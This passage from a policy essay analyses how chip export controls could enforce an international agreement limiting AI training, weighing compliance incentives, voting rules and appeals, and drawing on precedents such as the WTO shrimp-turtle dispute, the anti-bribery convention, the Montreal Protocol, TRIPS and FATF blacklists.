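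For AI, the managerial school would predict many unintentional breaches. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits on the number of calculations used to train a system, with a lower limit for further training of an existing one. A company might apply the wrong limit, or a ministry with few engineers might not know what its data centres were running. Cutting off chips would do little to fix either problem, and a clear ruling or a visiting expert would help more.

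By the reasoning of Downs and colleagues, states would probably comply with an agreement to publish safety tests even without the threat of a penalty, because many companies already publish them. The proposal by Scher and colleagues demands far more. It would cap training at a third of the computation used for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in 2024, and so forbid what companies already do. Downs and colleagues would expect this to lead to secret training runs unless the penalty was severe, even if states had complied with the safety-testing agreement.

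Both schools could be right about different breaches. The more important disagreement is over how many breaches an agreement can survive. Chayes and Chayes say that a treaty needs only an "acceptable" level of compliance, given the interests it protects. Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every intellectual task. They believe that a single such system, built anywhere, could kill everyone. If they are right, even one successful breach could be catastrophic, so an agreement cannot rely on most states complying. If the dangers build up more gradually, an agreement can tolerate occasional breaches while the parties resolve them, much as trade agreements do.

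### When cheating pays

Suppose that some governments would cheat deliberately if it paid. In practice inspectors may miss the breach, or the suppliers may not agree to act on it, so a government will discount the penalty by its chance of escaping. It complies when

*G* < *p* × *L*

where *G* is its gain from cheating, *p* is the chance of detection and denial, and *L* is the loss from denial. The chance *p* combines two others: the chance that somebody detects the breach, and the chance that the suppliers then cut off the chips and keep them cut off. If punishment is certain, *p* is 1 and the condition becomes the rule from the tariff model, that the penalty must exceed the gain.

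In a hypothetical example, a secret training project would be worth $20 billion to a country, and losing access to advanced chips would cost it $50 billion. Inspectors or foreign intelligence agencies have a 60 percent chance of finding the project. If they find it, there is a 90 percent chance that the suppliers cut the country off. The country's expected loss is 0.6 × 0.9 × $50 billion, or $27 billion. This is more than the $20 billion gain, so the country complies. The table changes the loss from a cutoff and the chance that suppliers impose one, but keeps the gain and the chance of detection the same.

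| Invented case | Chance that denial follows detection | Loss from denial | Expected loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers cooperate, no substitutes | 90% | $50 billion | $27 billion | Complies |
| Mild allied resistance | 75% | $50 billion | $22.5 billion | Complies |
| Some home-grown chips | 90% | $40 billion | $21.6 billion | Complies |
| Mild resistance and some home-grown chips | 75% | $40 billion | $18 billion | Cheats |
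| Strong allied resistance | 50% | $50 billion | $15 billion | Cheats |
| Home-grown chips replace half the loss | 90% | $25 billion | $13.5 billion | Cheats |

Allied resistance or home-grown chips can each reverse the result if the problem is serious enough, and mild versions of both can do it together. A supplier government might resist without open defiance by being slow to investigate smuggling, or by helping its companies replace American parts so that US law no longer covers their products. Buyers who can get home-grown chips lose less when they are denied US-controlled ones, and China's progress suggests that this loss is already shrinking for some buyers.

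US export law mainly raises the chance that a country caught cheating will be denied chips, since TSMC has to obey it whatever the government in Taipei decides. Its effect on detection is less clear. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls can concentrate chips in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to cooperate for inspections to work. But detection also depends on customs records and intelligence that other governments volunteer, and Hurd's account suggests that coercion is a poor way to get them. Washington could therefore become better able to punish violations but less able to identify who committed them.

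Whether the threat of losing chips deters a government also depends on what it expects to gain by cheating. No likely loss of chips would deter a government that expected its project to bring lasting military dominance. Scher and colleagues think a government that understood the danger would see no gain at all, because the resulting system would kill everyone, including its makers. Chip denial should therefore make the most difference to governments that see a real but limited advantage in cheating.

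The condition also has to hold for the United States, and American export law cannot deter the American government. In a US-led agreement, outsiders would have to trust Washington to keep the limits it enforced on them. China would hardly accept this in a jointly led agreement. As a possible remedy, Scher and colleagues mention that American and Chinese officials could install switches inside large clusters of AI chips that would let either country permanently shut down the other's. They leave this out of their draft, which relies mostly on inspection and on each country's intelligence agencies.

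### Joining is a separate decision

A penalty for cheating gives a state no reason to join. If outsiders can buy chips freely, the penalty may even be a reason to stay out, since only members risk punishment. Most proposals for using chip leverage therefore deny chips to outsiders as well as to members that cheat.

The invented country's access to chips is worth $50 billion. If obeying the limits costs it $20 billion, the same amount it would gain by cheating, it has $30 billion left as a member. If outsiders can buy chips, it stays out and keeps the full $50 billion. If the suppliers refuse outsiders, it has to rely on substitutes. It still stays out if those are worth $40 billion. If they are worth $25 billion, it joins but then cheats, because the $20 billion gain exceeds its expected loss of $13.5 billion from being caught.

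Denial is better at getting states to join than at getting them to comply, because everyone can see which states have not joined, whereas a secret project may never be discovered. An agreement backed by US leverage could therefore attract many members and still have a serious cheating problem. Critics raise a separate problem, that states which join under pressure may not believe in the rules. The invented country has no feelings about American power and cheats only because it benefits.

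### The cost of waiting for every supplier

Negotiators could avoid much of the criticism by waiting until every supplier state had ratified, but each state could then block the agreement until its demands were met. The Netherlands could hold out for compensation for ASML, and Taiwan or South Korea for security guarantees. Even without such bargaining, requiring all four to ratify makes delay more likely. If each had an 80 percent chance of ratifying within two years (another invented figure), and their decisions were independent, the chance that all four would do so is 41 percent.

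Whether suppliers hold these vetoes depends partly on how the treaty is drafted. A treaty can take effect once a set number of states have ratified it, and a supplier can restrict exports under its own law without ratifying anything, as the Netherlands and Japan did in 2023. Supplier governments also have their own reasons to fear dangerous AI, so concessions are not their only reason to consent. The hold-out problem is most serious when a supplier refuses both to ratify and to adopt matching controls. US law could get round that refusal, but Washington would then have a veto too, because a president could order export licences to be granted.

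The harm a delay does depends on the agreement's purpose. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that the most advanced chips are hard to stockpile because they go out of date within years or even months. A company that stops buying new ones soon falls behind the leaders. If the aim is to keep rule-breakers from competing at the frontier, a few months' delay matters little.

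A state could break a fixed limit on AI training using old chips. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take two years to reach the training limit in their draft agreement. At the same rate, 1,000 would take about twelve days. A state that bought several thousand before the agreement took effect could break the limit many times over without buying another chip. Cutting off its chip supply would still hurt its economy but would not prevent the breach. The draft therefore goes well beyond export controls. It would require members to declare every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s and open it to inspection, and it would allow the two leading powers to cap the world's production of AI chips.

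Stockpiled chipmaking machines are a bigger worry than stockpiled chips, because a chip factory can go on producing for many years. Scher and colleagues would normally approve sales of AI chips between members, but would allow sales of chipmaking machines only if the US and China both agreed. The case against waiting is strongest for these machines, because the Netherlands and Japan make many of the crucial ones and deliver more each month that negotiations continue.

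### What the proposals say about consent

Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, models his proposed Secure Chips Agreement on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which bars its members from exporting nuclear material to states without international safeguards. His agreement would similarly restrict exports of large quantities of advanced AI chips. An international agency would judge whether each country regulated its most powerful AI properly, and a country that failed could not import the chips until it complied. He expects the agency to consist of American allies, without China, so the US would lead the agreement.

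Belfield thinks only a small group of states would need to take an active part, because a few allied countries control the supply chain. He says the existing controls rely on the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea, and he expects them to join for their own reasons, such as fear of unsafe systems built elsewhere. He is less concerned with the consent of buyers. He argues that once the regime exists, states will have an incentive to take part even if they didn't agree with it at first, because they will want to keep their access to chips. He is probably right about who would join, but consent given on those terms would hardly be voluntary.

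Belfield concedes several objections. Denying states chips would encourage smuggling and rival supply chains. It would also divide the world into states that are allowed to have the most powerful AI and states that aren't, and large buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates could resent it. China might see it as hostile. Belfield replies that China was already cut off from advanced chips and that his agreement would at least offer it a way to regain access. This reply was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because the US now allows some advanced chips to be sold to China.

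The plan in O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) would give buyers more influence. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI, share its benefits, and act together to stop outsiders from undermining either commitment. The US and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept the terms could join. O'Keefe says the power to deny chips and data centres "undergirds the whole agreement", and that a member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of access. He also wants countries in the Global South to help shape the agreement from the beginning and to choose the help they receive, such as cash, computing capacity or cheap access to AI models.

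Sharing benefits is meant to make the plan more legitimate, but it would also give members more reason to comply. A member that receives valuable services every year has more to lose from expulsion, so *L* rises without any new threat. But if members hand over chips or the models themselves instead of services, a state can take them and leave, and O'Keefe warns against this.

O'Keefe goes further than Belfield on the consent of suppliers. He says that export controls depend on allies' cooperation, and suggests that allies may want formal procedures to "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states". But he also says that powerful members such as the US correct others' lapses partly by enforcing their own laws abroad, and he does not say whether the procedures should limit this too.

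Scher and colleagues have drafted an agreement that the US and China would lead jointly. The two countries would be the first members of its governing council, and each would have a veto. Members, including China, would by default refuse to sell AI chips or chipmaking machines to non-member states. A state that withdrew would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking machines. Scher and colleagues admit that withdrawal would be hard to deter, and cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

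Other countries could recommend amendments to the rules, but only the council could adopt them. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have no seat at first, although the authors expect that states with particular leverage over AI might gain one. Taiwan would declare itself bound without signing, as it does with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A supplier state that joined on these terms would have consented to the original rules, but not to any changes the US and China later made.

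A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, shows that the leverage does not depend on this kind of government. It comes from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for a halt to superintelligence research. Its rule on exports to outsiders is almost identical, but every member has a vote in a general conference. Five of the council's fifteen seats go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and the conference elects the other ten with regard to geography. No council member has a veto, and an amendment fails if any member of the treaty objects. Both drafts allow military action as a last resort, after trade restrictions and sanctions.

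Under all these plans, states would restrict their own exporters according to common rules. None has to be read as endorsing US action against ASML or TSMC over their governments' objections, and none explains what would happen if a supplier refused to take part. Under either superintelligence draft, members would stop selling AI chips to the Netherlands if it stayed out, but nothing in the text would stop ASML from selling machines to other non-members. To prevent those sales, members would have to offer the Dutch better terms, put pressure on them, or use the American rule that already covers those machines.

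## The case for leverage under jointly agreed rules

If an AI agreement needs the threat of chip denial, and critics object mainly to Washington alone controlling that threat, an obvious compromise is to keep the threat but share control of it. The leverage exists regardless of what governments sign, but an agreement can settle who uses it and on what grounds. BIS might still refuse export licences and TSMC might still stop shipments, but only after a body that other states helped set up had decided that someone broke the rules.

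Governments have already fought over how far a powerful state may use its market to change other countries' policies. That dispute was about shrimp.

### Shrimp and sea turtles

Shrimp nets drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, a grid with an escape hatch fitted into the net, lets most of them out. The United States made its own shrimp boats use the device, and a 1989 law known as Section 609 banned shrimp imports from countries that the State Department had not certified as protecting turtles to a comparable standard. The department at first applied the law only around the Caribbean and western Atlantic, but an American court ordered it to apply the law worldwide from May 1996. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the WTO.

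The case depended on Article XX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods. It lets a member break the usual rules to conserve natural resources, provided it also restricts its own producers or consumers and does not discriminate unfairly between countries. A WTO panel held that this exception could never cover a ban that made market access depend on other governments' policies. In 1998 the WTO's Appellate Body rejected that reasoning. Many measures Article XX permits set conditions of this kind, so the panel's view would have left the article with little use.

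The US lost anyway because of how it had run the scheme. In practice, its officials accepted only programmes essentially identical to the American one, whatever the local conditions. They even turned away shrimp caught with the approved device if the boat had fished in the waters of an uncertified country. Washington had negotiated a turtle treaty with countries in the Americas but had made no serious attempt at one with the four complainants. It gave the Caribbean group three years to adapt and everyone else four months. Countries that applied for certification got no formal hearing, no written reasons and no right of appeal.

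Congress left the statute as it was, but in 1999 the State Department issued new guidelines. A country could now qualify with a different programme if it was "comparable in effectiveness", and an applicant facing refusal would get an explanation and a chance to respond. American officials also joined talks on a turtle agreement for the Indian Ocean and South-East Asia, and helped to pay for them. Malaysia argued that Washington had to conclude an agreement before it could impose a ban. In 2001 the WTO Appellate Body disagreed, because this requirement would have given every negotiating partner a veto. It upheld the revised ban as long as the US kept making serious efforts to reach an agreement.

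Chang (2005), in *Environmental Trade Measures and GATT*, sees even the 1998 ruling as a large step towards accepting such measures, since it upheld the statute and faulted only parts of its implementation. Together the two rulings suggest that a state applying this kind of pressure must negotiate seriously with everyone affected, making a comparable effort with each. It must also accept different means to the same end, hold its own firms to the rule, and give a hearing to those it refuses.

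By that standard, BIS has treated the Netherlands fairly well, because its exemption for countries with equivalent controls resembles the 1999 guidelines. It has treated Malaysia much worse as a buyer of chips, because the November 2026 rule favours American-owned data centres there over local ones.

The test has weaknesses even in the shrimp case. Malaysia pointed out that a state could offer talks on its own standard, wait for them to fail, and then impose the standard and claim to have met the test. The test is also slow to apply. The worldwide ban began in May 1996 and the final ruling came in October 2001, and the US kept excluding shrimp in between.

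Chips differ from shrimp in two further ways. The shrimp ban closed the US's own market, whereas the foreign direct product rule lets the US block sales between other countries, as if it had forbidden Thailand to sell shrimp to Japan. Chip controls would also come under a different exception, Article XXI, which lets a member take action it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, such as an international emergency. That article has no clause against unfair discrimination. Since the 2019 ruling on Russia, a panel can ask whether a government invokes security in good faith, but it would have no clear basis for asking whether the US had negotiated with Malaysia first. States that wanted the Shrimp-Turtle test to apply to chip denial would have to write it into the AI agreement.

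### How a shared decision might work

Suppose Brazil has joined the agreement, and another member suspects it of hiding a large cluster of AI chips. Under present law BIS could simply start refusing licences, but under joint rules an international technical body would first have to find a breach. This answers the complaint, shared by China and buyers such as Brazil, that an interested competitor would be judging them.

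The delay would depend on the type of breach. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) concludes that members could track every new AI chip from the factory to a controlled data centre, because so few firms make the chips. With such records, the technical body could establish fairly quickly that 5,000 chips were not where Brazil had said. It would have more trouble establishing what the chips had been used for. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that international proposals depend on tools that are not yet good enough, such as meters built into chips and cryptographic proof that a training run kept within the limits.

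The body would therefore need inspectors and tips from national intelligence agencies. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relied partly on such agencies and on whistleblowers to detect secret work in Iraq and Iran, according to *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026). But if the evidence against Brazil came mainly from American spies, Brazil would again depend on Washington's word. If the body accepted only evidence it could check for itself, it would miss some breaches.

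Once the body had found a breach, the exporting states could vote on whether to cut Brazil off. A vote would meet the main complaint of the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea, that another government decides what their companies may sell. None of the main proposals guarantees them a vote. The draft by Scher and colleagues comes closest, since its council of the US and China could invite other members to join its debates but not to vote.

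How much a vote weakens deterrence depends heavily on the voting rule. As an invented example, suppose the US and the four supplier states each have an 80 percent chance of supporting a cutoff and decide independently. A cutoff would follow a proven breach only 33 percent of the time if all five must agree, but 94 percent of the time if three votes are enough. In the earlier example, where cheating was worth $20 billion, the country would expect to lose about $10 billion under unanimity, so it would cheat. Under majority voting it would expect to lose about $28 billion, so it would comply.

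Majority voting would sometimes force the Netherlands to restrict exports against its wishes. But the Dutch would have agreed to the procedure in advance and could hope to win the next vote, which is more control than they have over BIS's decisions.

Brazil could then appeal. This would answer the four shrimp exporters' successful complaint that officials could refuse them without a hearing or reasons. If shipments continued during the appeal, Brazil could use the time to stock up. Suspending them would do less damage, because suppliers can deliver wrongly withheld chips later but can rarely recover chips they should not have sent. Someone who had not made the original decision would have to hear the appeal. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council that rules on violations also hears complaints that members have misused their enforcement powers.

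If Brazil kept the rules, the agreement could entitle it to buy chips. This would address dependent buyers' worry that Washington might keep adding conditions. Scher and colleagues stop short of an entitlement, but they presume that chip sales between members will go ahead. In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper from the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, Stauffacher (2026) argues that most countries will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He also warns that many developing countries feel the nuclear powers never properly kept their promise to share peaceful nuclear technology.

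A guaranteed right to buy chips would make enforcement less certain, because a state could comply until it had enough chips and then leave. The United States would also lose the option of trading chip licences for concessions on other matters. In a shortage, the right would be of little use to Brazil, because richer customers could outbid it.

### Rules that bind Washington too

A fair procedure for Brazil would not satisfy China if American companies could train whatever they liked. Applying the same limits to US developers answers the charge that the agreement exists to keep them ahead. Stauffacher proposes binding rules only for systems that are far more capable than earlier ones and took at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations to train. Because such rules depend on what a system can do, they apply equally to American, Chinese and European models, and he thinks this would allow rivals to agree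 on them.

The US would bear most of the burden. Scher and colleagues, whose limits are far lower, say the US would give up its technological lead under their agreement. They would also require American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs in writing and on site, so either country could delay the other's companies. Equal limits can still have unequal effects. Under their draft, a country that had powerful models at signing could generally keep using them, but a country without any could not train its own to match.

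Supplier states would gain most directly from a rule that ended US controls once those states adopted their own. BIS can now withdraw the exemption, but a treaty could make it permanent. The MATCH Act contains a version of this idea for allies that align with US rules.

Someone would have to judge whether a country's controls were good enough. If BIS did, it would be certifying Dutch export law much as the State Department once certified shrimp fleets. The technical body could instead judge whether the Dutch controls were comparable in effectiveness, which would let the Netherlands write its own law. But a government could pass a strict law and then hire too few people to enforce it. By the time the body noticed, ASML might have delivered machines that would make chips for years, and no American rule would remain to block the shipments.

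### Licences and quotas

Some proposals would replace case-by-case punishment with a permanent system for allocating chips. The simplest, described by Scher and Thiergart, is a common list of countries to which members control exports of AI chips and major components, so a seller would in effect need a licence from an international authority.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a fuller scheme for a "Compute Pause Button". An international council would decide which chips to control, sort buyers into classes, and set how many chips each could have. National agencies would then issue or refuse the licences, as they do under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The chipmaking states would also limit total production. For example, the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might agree on national quotas and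 divide them among their manufacturers. A company that exceeded its quota could lose its production licence or its access to lithography machines and design software.

With a quota, buyers would know in advance how many chips they could have, so officials would have less room to favour or punish them sale by sale. But somebody has to set the quota, and Al Ramiah and colleagues take OPEC, a group of oil exporters, as one of their models. That is not reassuring for countries that import all their chips. Giving suppliers a vote gives buyers no say, and buyers might find five governments as hard to influence as one.

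It also matters which organization hosts the council. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest the G7, the OECD (a group of mostly rich democracies) or the United Nations. China belongs only to the United Nations, and Taiwan belongs to none of the three, so Taiwan would need a special arrangement or would have to carry out decisions in which it had no vote.

Like Belfield in his Secure Chips Agreement, Al Ramiah and colleagues draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which the IAEA inspects and can report violations to the UN Security Council. Nuclear enforcement has been less collective than they suggest when they say that no state acts alone. Scher and colleagues point to the cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges that the US and Israel reportedly carried out around 2010, and to both countries' air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025.

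### Vetoes and emergencies

Iran's experience supports the critics' main doubt about joint rules, that a powerful state will ignore them when the stakes are high. Such a state may not even need to break the rules, as *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* notes that states with a Security Council veto can shield themselves and their allies from nuclear sanctions. The draft by Scher and colleagues has the same weakness because its council decides by consensus. The council could not find the US or China in breach, or order a surprise inspection of either, without that country's consent. The two countries would instead watch each other through their own intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues also concede that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires.

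The shrimp case is some evidence that the US would accept a decision against it. After losing, Washington rewrote its guidelines and paid for talks in Asia, though nobody could have forced it to do either. But little was at stake for the US, and it has since disabled the Appellate Body by blocking appointments. A better reason to expect restraint is that the other exporters could withhold their cooperation. If BIS ignored a vote, the Netherlands and Japan could stop sharing customs records or enforce their own controls less strictly, and Washington would have to police the whole supply chain alone.

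Defenders of US leverage worry that a joint body would still be arguing when a dangerous system finished training. Under a unanimity rule, an accused state would need only one ally to block a cutoff. Deadlines would help. Scher and colleagues would give an accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The exporters could also reverse the voting burden, as the WTO did for its rulings in the 1990s, so that a cutoff would go ahead unless a majority voted to stop it.

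The rules could let any exporter, including the US, suspend shipments for thirty days in an emergency. Shipments would then resume unless the technical body had found a breach. Scher and colleagues propose a similar rule for changing the training limits. The head of their technical body could change them at once if delay posed a security risk, but the change would expire after thirty days without the council's approval.

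Such a power would give BIS back some of its discretion, and the agreement would need a rule against suspending the same country repeatedly on the same evidence. Thirty days might also be too short. Inspectors could probably count missing chips in that time, but might need several months to prove that a secret training run took place. The negotiators would then have to either allow longer suspensions, which would hurt countries that turned out to be innocent, or let the body act on weaker proof.

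## What happened when other international regimes began with pressure from powerful states

Critics of US leverage predict that states will stay out of an AI agreement they see as imposed on them. Five earlier cases in which powerful states pressured others offer a rough test of that prediction: the international rules on bribing foreign officials, on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, on patents and copyright, and on money laundering, and the American sanctions that drove European companies out of Iran. Nearly every country in the world eventually joined three of the five, which counts against the prediction. However, joining was a poor guide to whether states kept the rules or thought them fair.

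### Bribery of foreign officials

In the 1970s the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that more than 400 American companies had bribed foreign officials. Congress made such payments a crime in the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977. American companies then complained that their European competitors could still pay bribes, and in some countries deduct them from tax. The US government spent years urging other rich countries to adopt the same ban. In 1997 the 29 members of the OECD and five other states signed the Anti-Bribery Convention, which requires each party to make foreign bribery a crime.

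The harsher pressure came after they had signed. The American law also covers foreign companies that list shares on an American exchange, and in the 2000s prosecutors began using it against them regularly. In *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, Brewster (2025) writes that other governments mostly left enforcement to the US and tolerated prosecutions of their own companies. In an earlier article, Brewster argues that the convention made those prosecutions legitimate because it had already established the ban on bribery as binding law.

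The signatures came first, so this case is not evidence that coercion brings states into an agreement. Members also did not punish countries for staying out. The convention had 46 parties in June 2026, according to the OECD (2026). The list in the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery* includes Russia and Brazil but not China or India. The convention's main inducement is that a country must sign it before joining the OECD. The Centre of Policy and Legal Reform reports that Ukraine's parliament approved the convention in March 2026 for that reason.

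The evidence about compliance is better. In *The Long Arm of the Law*, Kaczmarek and Newman (2011) tested whether American prosecutions led other governments to enforce their own bribery laws. For the years 1998 to 2008, they measured how long each of the convention's original members took to complete its first case. Countries where American prosecutors had gone after a local company were twenty times more likely to enforce their laws. Germany and Britain seemed to fit, since both began only after US cases against Daimler and British Aerospace. Kaczmarek and Newman argued that foreign prosecutions make it harder for governments to do nothing, because companies learn that they may be punished anyway and prosecutors at home find it easier to get money and political support.

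Acorn and Allen (2021), in *Transnational Legal Spillover*, repeated the test with ten more years of data. The effect of American prosecutions on a country's first case shrank by 80 to 85 percent, and when later cases were counted too, it was no longer distinguishable from zero. American prosecutions also did not predict a first case once Acorn and Allen controlled for how much each country exported to very corrupt places. Germany and Britain, for example, do a lot of business abroad, so they were likely both to attract American prosecutors and to have cases of their own to bring. Two decades after the convention took effect, eight of its original parties had still not completed a case.

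The newer result is more reliable because it uses better data and measures continued enforcement, not just a first attempt. American pressure may get a government to act once, but there is little sign that it leads to continued enforcement. Under an AI agreement, a supplier state might open one smuggling case after Washington complained and then ignore later ones. Some bribery also shifted from companies based in member countries to competitors based elsewhere, much as Huawei might pick up customers that TSMC had to refuse.

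Foreign governments complained of American dominance, and several changed their criminal law so that their own prosecutors could take part in bribery cases. In 2022 the Swiss company ABB settled charges that it had bribed officials at South Africa's state electricity company. American, Swiss, German and South African authorities worked out the terms together, and South Africa received the largest share of the penalties. Brewster finds that joint settlements became the norm in the biggest cases. American officials accepted them because foreign partners brought evidence, but kept much of the control because they could threaten higher penalties.

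President Trump suspended enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in February 2025, and new guidelines that June emphasised bribery that had cost American companies business. In the Corporate Crime Reporter interview *Rachel Brewster on the Rise of Global FCPA Settlements*, Brewster said she knew of no joint settlements under the new administration.

### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its Article 4 told members to stop trading in these chemicals with countries that had not joined. Members had to ban imports first, then exports, then imports of products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Countries outside the treaty therefore lost both suppliers and customers. These trade bans are the closest precedent for a rule that denies AI chips to non-members.

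Unlike US export law, the Montreal Protocol's trade ban was agreed by the treaty's members, and each applied it to its own trade. The protocol could not take effect until it had been ratified by at least eleven states accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, so no single government could have brought it into force.

According to the text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme, Article 4 also let a country that had not joined keep trading if a meeting of the members found that it was keeping to the limits and had supplied the data to prove it. An AI agreement could make the same exception for a state that accepted inspectors but refused, for political reasons, to sign a US-led treaty.

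Brack concludes in *International Trade and the Montreal Protocol* that the trade limits did much to attract signatories. The negotiators disagreed afterwards about whether this had been the main purpose, and some thought the limits were chiefly meant to stop factories moving to countries without controls. *Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023), a technical note for negotiators of a plastics treaty, recommends such provisions because they keep outsiders from benefiting from other countries' sacrifices.

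The trade limits alone did not bring in China and India, the two largest holdouts. Most households in both countries did not yet own a refrigerator, and their governments wanted richer countries to pay for the switch to other chemicals. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing countries also got ten extra years to meet the limits.

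Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol, and the parties have phased out about 99 percent of the chemicals it covers. But smugglers ran a black market in CFCs in the 1990s, and Russia missed its 1996 deadline. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned chemical, CFC-11, were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China cracked down.

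Developing countries complained mostly about money. Duval asks whether a rich country broke the treaty if it did not pay its share into the fund, and what poorer members could do about it. Such a dispute is much milder than one over whether the treaty should exist.

### Patents and copyright

TRIPS, the Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights, obliges WTO members to protect patents, copyright and trademarks. When negotiations began in 1986, more than 50 countries granted no patents on medicines. A 1970 Indian law had abolished patents on drugs, though not on ways of making them, and Indian companies had built a large industry that copied foreign medicines and sold them cheaply. American companies, above all drug makers, wanted the copying to stop.

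The US applied pressure through Section 301 of its trade law, which allowed it to retaliate against countries that protected American intellectual property poorly. In 1988 it put 100 percent tariffs on some Brazilian goods because of a dispute over drug patents. From 1989 it published a yearly list of offenders, called Special 301. Drahos (2001), in *Negotiating Intellectual Property Rights*, argues that the US needed to discipline Brazil and India in particular, because they led the opposition.

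India gave way in April 1989 and agreed to negotiate on patent standards. A. V. Ganesan, who became India's chief negotiator soon afterwards, accepts that American pressure was "the prime reason". His account appears in a book of negotiators' recollections that also contains a review by Taubman (2015). Indian clothing exporters faced losing American sales over a quarrel that had nothing to do with them. But India was also starting to open its economy, and other developing countries were already softening their positions, some because they hoped to sell more farm goods. Without an agreement, India would have had to face American demands alone. Common rules and a shared procedure for disputes looked better in the long run, even if India disliked some of the rules.

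Unilateral pressure therefore made a multilateral treaty more attractive to one of the countries facing it. A government that already needs American licences for AI chips might likewise welcome an agreement that limited the reasons for refusing them, whatever it thought of how the talks began.

Participants in the TRIPS negotiations still disagree about how far the agreement was a negotiated exchange. In the South Centre's *History of the Negotiations of the TRIPS Agreement* (2025), Carlos Correa, who worked for the Argentine government at the time, recalls that rich countries would make no concessions on farm goods and textiles without a deal on intellectual property, and he calls the result coercion. Celso Amorim, who negotiated for Brazil, remembers working "under duress", according to Intellectual Property Watch. Taubman finds that the negotiators' accounts show a wider mix of interests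 than a contest between rich and poor countries.

Nearly every trading country accepted TRIPS because none could get the trade benefits of WTO membership without it. Most members changed their laws, but many enforced them weakly. Watal (2025), in *WTO TRIPS Agreement*, recounts the fight over compulsory licences, which let a government authorise others to make a patented product without the owner's permission. The US wanted to allow them only on narrow grounds. Other developing countries feared angering Washington by siding with India, but Europe, Canada and Japan supported India's wording, which left the US isolated. India later used the flexibility left in the text to pass a patent law that refuses protection for small changes to existing drugs unless they work significantly better.

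Resentment grew as AIDS spread and drug patents threatened to keep treatment out of reach of many Africans. Drahos points out in *TRIPS linking intellectual property to trade* that no African country had been in the inner circle of negotiators. In 2001 African governments led the negotiation of the Doha Declaration, in which WTO members confirmed that governments could grant compulsory licences and choose the grounds for them. Watal says the declaration restated rights already in the agreement. It still mattered because governments had been unsure whether they could use those rights safely.

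Neither the agreement nor the declaration ended the pressure. The US has kept India on its Special 301 list every year since 1989, and Watal expected new demands about medicines in the two countries' 2025 trade talks. India had hoped common rules would protect it from American demands, but they did so only in part.

### Money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which a group of mostly rich governments set up in 1989, has no treaty and cannot legally bind anyone. It publishes standards for stopping criminals from hiding money, for example by making banks identify their customers. Members at first relied on reviewing one another and rejected a blacklist, but in 2000 they began to name non-members they considered uncooperative. By October 2002 the list had eleven names, including Indonesia, Egypt and Nauru, and FATF had asked its members to take countermeasures against two of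 the others, Nigeria and Ukraine, according to IELR's *FATF Announces Collaboration with World Bank Group on Methodology, Acts on Non-Cooperative*.

Nearly every government has since committed to the standards, most through regional bodies modelled on FATF. Researchers disagree about why. Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, finds that banks moved money out of listed countries, and that listing significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question whether markets punish listed countries at all, finding no reliable fall in cross-border bank lending, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid after a listing. One likely reason is that banks buy detailed reports on individual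 customers, which are more informative than a list of countries.

Governments could still have changed their laws out of fear, since they act on the losses they expect, even if those losses may never have come. But many did little to make banks follow the new laws. The AI equivalent would be a state that banned large training runs, qualified for chips, and never hired anyone to check its data centres.

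The blacklist also annoyed the IMF, whose help FATF needed. The IMF wanted assessments of countries to be "uniform, voluntary, and cooperative". *Anti-Money Laundering* (2002), from the Bahamian financial industry body BFSB, reports that in 2002 the IMF made its acceptance of FATF's standards conditional on a pause in new blacklisting.

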